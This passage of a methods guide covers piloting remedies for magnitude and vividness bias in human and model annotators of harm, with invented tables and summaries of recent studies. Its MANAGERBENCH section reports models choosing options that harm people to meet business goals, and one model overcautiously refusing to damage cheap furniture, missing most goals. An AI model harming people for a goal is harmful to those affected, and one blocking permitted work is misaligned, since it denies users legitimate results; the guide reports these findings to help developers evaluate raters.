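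A fifth version omits the number to test whether including one affects the ratings. If the mean rating is 50 without a number, 61 for 4 people and 62 for 400, annotators are reacting to the presence of a number but not to its size.

The next table uses invented figures to show a remedy that worked. The magnitude effect is the average rise from 4 people to 400 with the wording unchanged, and the vividness effect is the average rise from plain to vivid wording with the number unchanged.

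| Protocol | Plain, 4 people | Plain, 400 people | Vivid, 4 people | Vivid, 400 people | Magnitude effect | Vividness effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 61 | 62 | 69 | 72 | 2 | 9 |
| With a fact panel | 47 | 71 | 57 | 79 | 23 | 9 |

If each of the eight means comes from 100 annotators and ratings have a standard deviation of 25, each effect has a margin of error of about 5 points and each change between protocols has a margin of about 7. The 21-point gain in the magnitude effect is therefore real, while the vividness effect may have risen or fallen by as much as 7 points. The panel has not removed the reaction to alarming words, and a dramatically written prompt still gets about 9 points more than it should.

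In the second table, the developer has added a patient's story to the same panel.

| Protocol | Plain, 4 people | Plain, 400 people | Vivid, 4 people | Vivid, 400 people | Magnitude effect | Vividness effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 61 | 62 | 69 | 72 | 2 | 9 |
| With a panel and a story | 45 | 67 | 68 | 92 | 23 | 24 |

With the story, annotators rate 4 people in agony (68) slightly above 400 people with severe pain (67). A developer who measured only the magnitude effect would miss this and think the two panels equally good. The annotators who read the story have become more responsive to everything, perhaps because it encouraged them to rate their own distress. Their gain in sensitivity to magnitude is still worth having, but the plain panel gained just as much, so the developer can drop the story.

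### Signs of failure

Some problems show up in the labels before anyone calculates an effect.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of small and large harms rise together | Annotators read the remedy as a general warning | Add examples where the harm is too small to matter |
| Labels bunch at the top level | The level is too broad, or annotators fear missing a danger | Record the number of people separately, and practise on gold items |
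| Answers match the panel's figures almost exactly | Annotators copy the panel | Plant errors in some panels, and ask for judgements the panel doesn't contain |
| Sensitivity fades after a week | Annotators forget the rule, stop reading the panel or have to hurry | Repeat the practice, and review deadlines |
| Agreement rises but labels miss the target | Everyone follows the same wrong rule | Compare labels with the target sheet, not only with each other |

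A rise in all the ratings doesn't prove that annotators have stopped responding to magnitude. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered the language model Qwen3 towards disgust. This raised its ratings of how wrong people's behaviour was overall, but mostly preserved the tendency of those ratings to rise with its ratings of the harm. A bad guideline could likewise raise annotators' ratings while leaving their response to magnitude mostly intact.

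Rising agreement is the most misleading of these signs, because managers usually welcome it. The pump item has four versions, and the laboratory test is the right choice only in the two with the largest supplies. If 60 per cent of annotators choose the test in every version under the existing protocol, two annotators picked at random agree 52 per cent of the time, and half of all labels are correct. If a new guideline that everyone reads as "water is serious" raises that share to 100 per cent, agreement becomes perfect, but still only half of the labels are correct.

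To check whether the remedy's effect fades, the developer gives every group new test items a week later. If the magnitude effect has fallen from 23 points to 9 in the panel group and stayed at 2 in the group with the existing protocol, this suggests the remedy is wearing off, but tighter deadlines could produce the same pattern because the group with the existing protocol has little sensitivity to lose. *Frozen by stress* found that stress increases scope insensitivity. Its participants were not annotators, but a developer who sees sensitivity fade should still look at workloads before rewriting the instructions.

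### Cost per label and a rule for stopping

Annotators in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) earned an average of £9.95 an hour for rating the toxicity and sentiment of sentences. The table applies that wage to four protocols. The other inputs are invented. Training takes one hour for the guideline and two for the severity scale, and its cost is spread over 500 labels per annotator. Each panel takes a specialist ten minutes at £60 an hour, and five annotators then use it.

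| Protocol | Minutes per label | Training and specialists, per label | Cost per label | Labels for £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 2 | none | 33p | 30,000 |
| Guideline | 2.5 | 2p | 43p | 23,000 |
| Severity scale | 3 | 4p | 54p | 19,000 |
| Fact panel | 3 | £2 | £2.50 | 4,000 |

A specialist costs much more than an extra minute of an annotator's time. Buying 30,000 cheap labels won't make up for insensitivity to magnitude, because averaging removes random errors but not a fault that all the annotators share. However, 4,000 labels may be too few to train a good reward model. If the developer reserves panels for the tenth of prompts with the most at stake, the average cost is 55p.

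The developer also has to decide beforehand when to stop the pilot. Checking the results after every batch and stopping at the first significant one makes false successes much more likely. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5 per cent level, a remedy that does nothing has about a 14 per cent chance of passing at least one. A rule for the example above could be:

The team should test the planned number of annotators before looking at the results. It should adopt a remedy if the 95 per cent interval for the gain in the magnitude effect lies above 10 points and the interval for the change in the vividness effect lies below 8 points. It should test again after a week and drop the remedy if the magnitude effect has fallen by more than half. If no remedy passes in two rounds, the team should stop testing remedies and send high-stakes items to specialists.

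The plain panel passes the first test, with a gain of 14 to 28 points and a change in the vividness effect between −7 and 7. The panel with the story has the same gain but fails because its vividness effect rose by 8 to 22 points. A fall from 23 points to 9 would then rule out the plain panel too, unless a refresher restored the effect. The thresholds are arbitrary, and a developer with different costs could set others in advance.

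### The same pilot with model raters

Language models now do much of the annotation that people used to do, and a developer can give them the same versions of the same items, with some changes to the analysis. Thirty answers from one model show only how much that model's answers vary by chance, so they can't replace answers from 30 annotators, and the money is better spent on more items and several models. A remedy that worked on people also needs to be tested again on models. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added phrases such as "feeling pride" or "feeling remorse" to descriptions of unchanged actions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the most sensitive of seven models raised its acceptability ratings by an average of 1.21 points for positive emotions and lowered them by 1.15 for negative ones, while human annotators showed no systematic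 shift. In up to 20 per cent of cases, the added emotion made a model rate unreasonable claims above reasonable ones.

The most direct evidence on magnitude comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026). They asked models to rate, from −50 to +50, how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, and fitted a curve whose exponent is a scope elasticity. When nine models rated each sum in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. Two of these models were also tested in the other formats.

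| What the model saw | Exponent, two models |
|---|---|
| One sum per prompt | 0.16–0.20 |
| One sum, with its own earlier ratings | 0.34–0.56 |
| All the sums in one prompt | 0.87–0.98 |

With one sum per prompt, these two models rated the feeling about £12 only roughly twice as strong as the feeling about £0.20. With all the sums together, they rated it 35 to 55 times as strong. This resembles the gap between split-sample and within-subject tests in people, and it has the same ambiguity, since a model given a list of amounts may just spread its ratings in proportion to them. The outcomes were also small sums of money rather than harms to people. Still, a developer whose model raters judge one item at a time shouldn't assume that the ratings reflect magnitude. Putting the same few reference items in every prompt might help, and the pilot can test this.

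### Models that react to wording

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule. They reworded each dilemma to spell out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, to describe suffering vividly, or to replace a stranger with a relative. The number of people and the main outcomes stayed the same. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, responses shifted by 8 points for spelling out the harm, 11 for vivid suffering and 12 for relatives.

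On average, the models' answers changed about as much as people's, but there were striking differences on individual dilemmas. One dilemma was about banning a controversial user from a social media platform. When the text spelled out the harm a ban would prevent, people's answers shifted moderately, but some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it. Mentioning a victim's "sleepless nights and anxiety" also completely reversed some models' answers. A developer should therefore check the largest shifts on individual items as well as the average.

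The study tested vividness but not magnitude, because the size of the harm never changed. It can't show whether the same models would respond differently to 400 victims than to 4. Not all the shifts are mistakes, since many people think it matters whether a victim is a relative. The researchers acknowledge that they had no control for morally irrelevant changes to the text, so some of the effect may come from the rewording itself.

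News headlines are a closer parallel to severity labels. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) wrote five headlines for each of 60 events, half of them real, and asked four Chinese models to rate each event's severity from 1 to 5. Compared with a neutral headline, one with emotional wording and an approximate number raised the rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive one lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52. Giving the models the body of the article as well reduced this bias by 54 to 80 per cent. If those reductions apply to the emotional headlines, 0.16 to 0.35 points of the effect remained.

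This supports giving model raters the full facts, as a fact panel is meant to do. But each event stayed the same size, so the study can't show whether the article made ratings rise more steeply with magnitude. The emotional headline also combined alarming words with a number, and a pilot needs to test these separately. The reported differences have no confidence intervals that account for repeated ratings of the same event.

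### Models that choose between harm and profit

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of harm. It put models in the role of a manager who can meet a business goal by harming people or miss it by choosing a safe option. The harmful option carried a risk of 5 or 15 per cent and a business benefit of 10 or 50 per cent. Every model chose the harmful option less often when the risk was 15 per cent than when it was 5. The larger benefit led several models to choose it more often but barely affected the most cautious ones, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

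The models responded to magnitude, at least when the harm tripled. But they were choosing an action under pressure to perform, and two levels of harm are too few to tell whether the response would continue over a ten-thousandfold range. The researchers also set no target for the response, so it is unknown whether it was strong enough.

Simhi and colleagues also found that models avoided harm more often in scenarios that people perceived as more harmful. This is weaker evidence about magnitude than it appears. The researchers sorted whole categories of harm and types of business using ratings from 25 people, and the two sets of scenarios differ in subject as well as severity. "Small injuries" was the most clearly harmful category, well ahead of losing a job. Raters judged which of two options was more harmful and by how much, so a minor harm that nobody could dispute may have scored higher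 than a serious one that some people doubted.

Their control set is worth copying. In these scenarios, the harmful option damages only cheap furniture, so a sensible manager would take it. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harm to people 96 per cent of the time, but it also protected the furniture in most control scenarios and met its goal in only 13 per cent of them. A developer can use such items to find model raters that choose caution whatever the stakes. Many models had the opposite fault and chose the harmful option, even though the models' ratings of which option was more harmful were close to people's. A model rater that passes a test with severity ratings could therefore still fail at pairwise comparisons, so the pilot should use the same format as the project.

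Costs need particular attention in those comparisons. *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that language models gave more weight to emotion and less to cost than people did when deciding whether to punish unfair behaviour. If model raters treat the pump items the same way, they will give too little weight to the $2,000.

Larger models still need the test, because they are not always less sensitive to context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the two largest of four Qwen models reacted less to contextual cues than the two smaller ones, but a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters reacted about three times as strongly as one with 4 billion. Results in one language also may not hold in another. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that four of the five models playing its games responded most to the size of the payoffs when the prompt was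 in English. A developer who tests model raters in English and then uses them on Hindi or Spanish prompts may overestimate how much the labels reflect magnitude.
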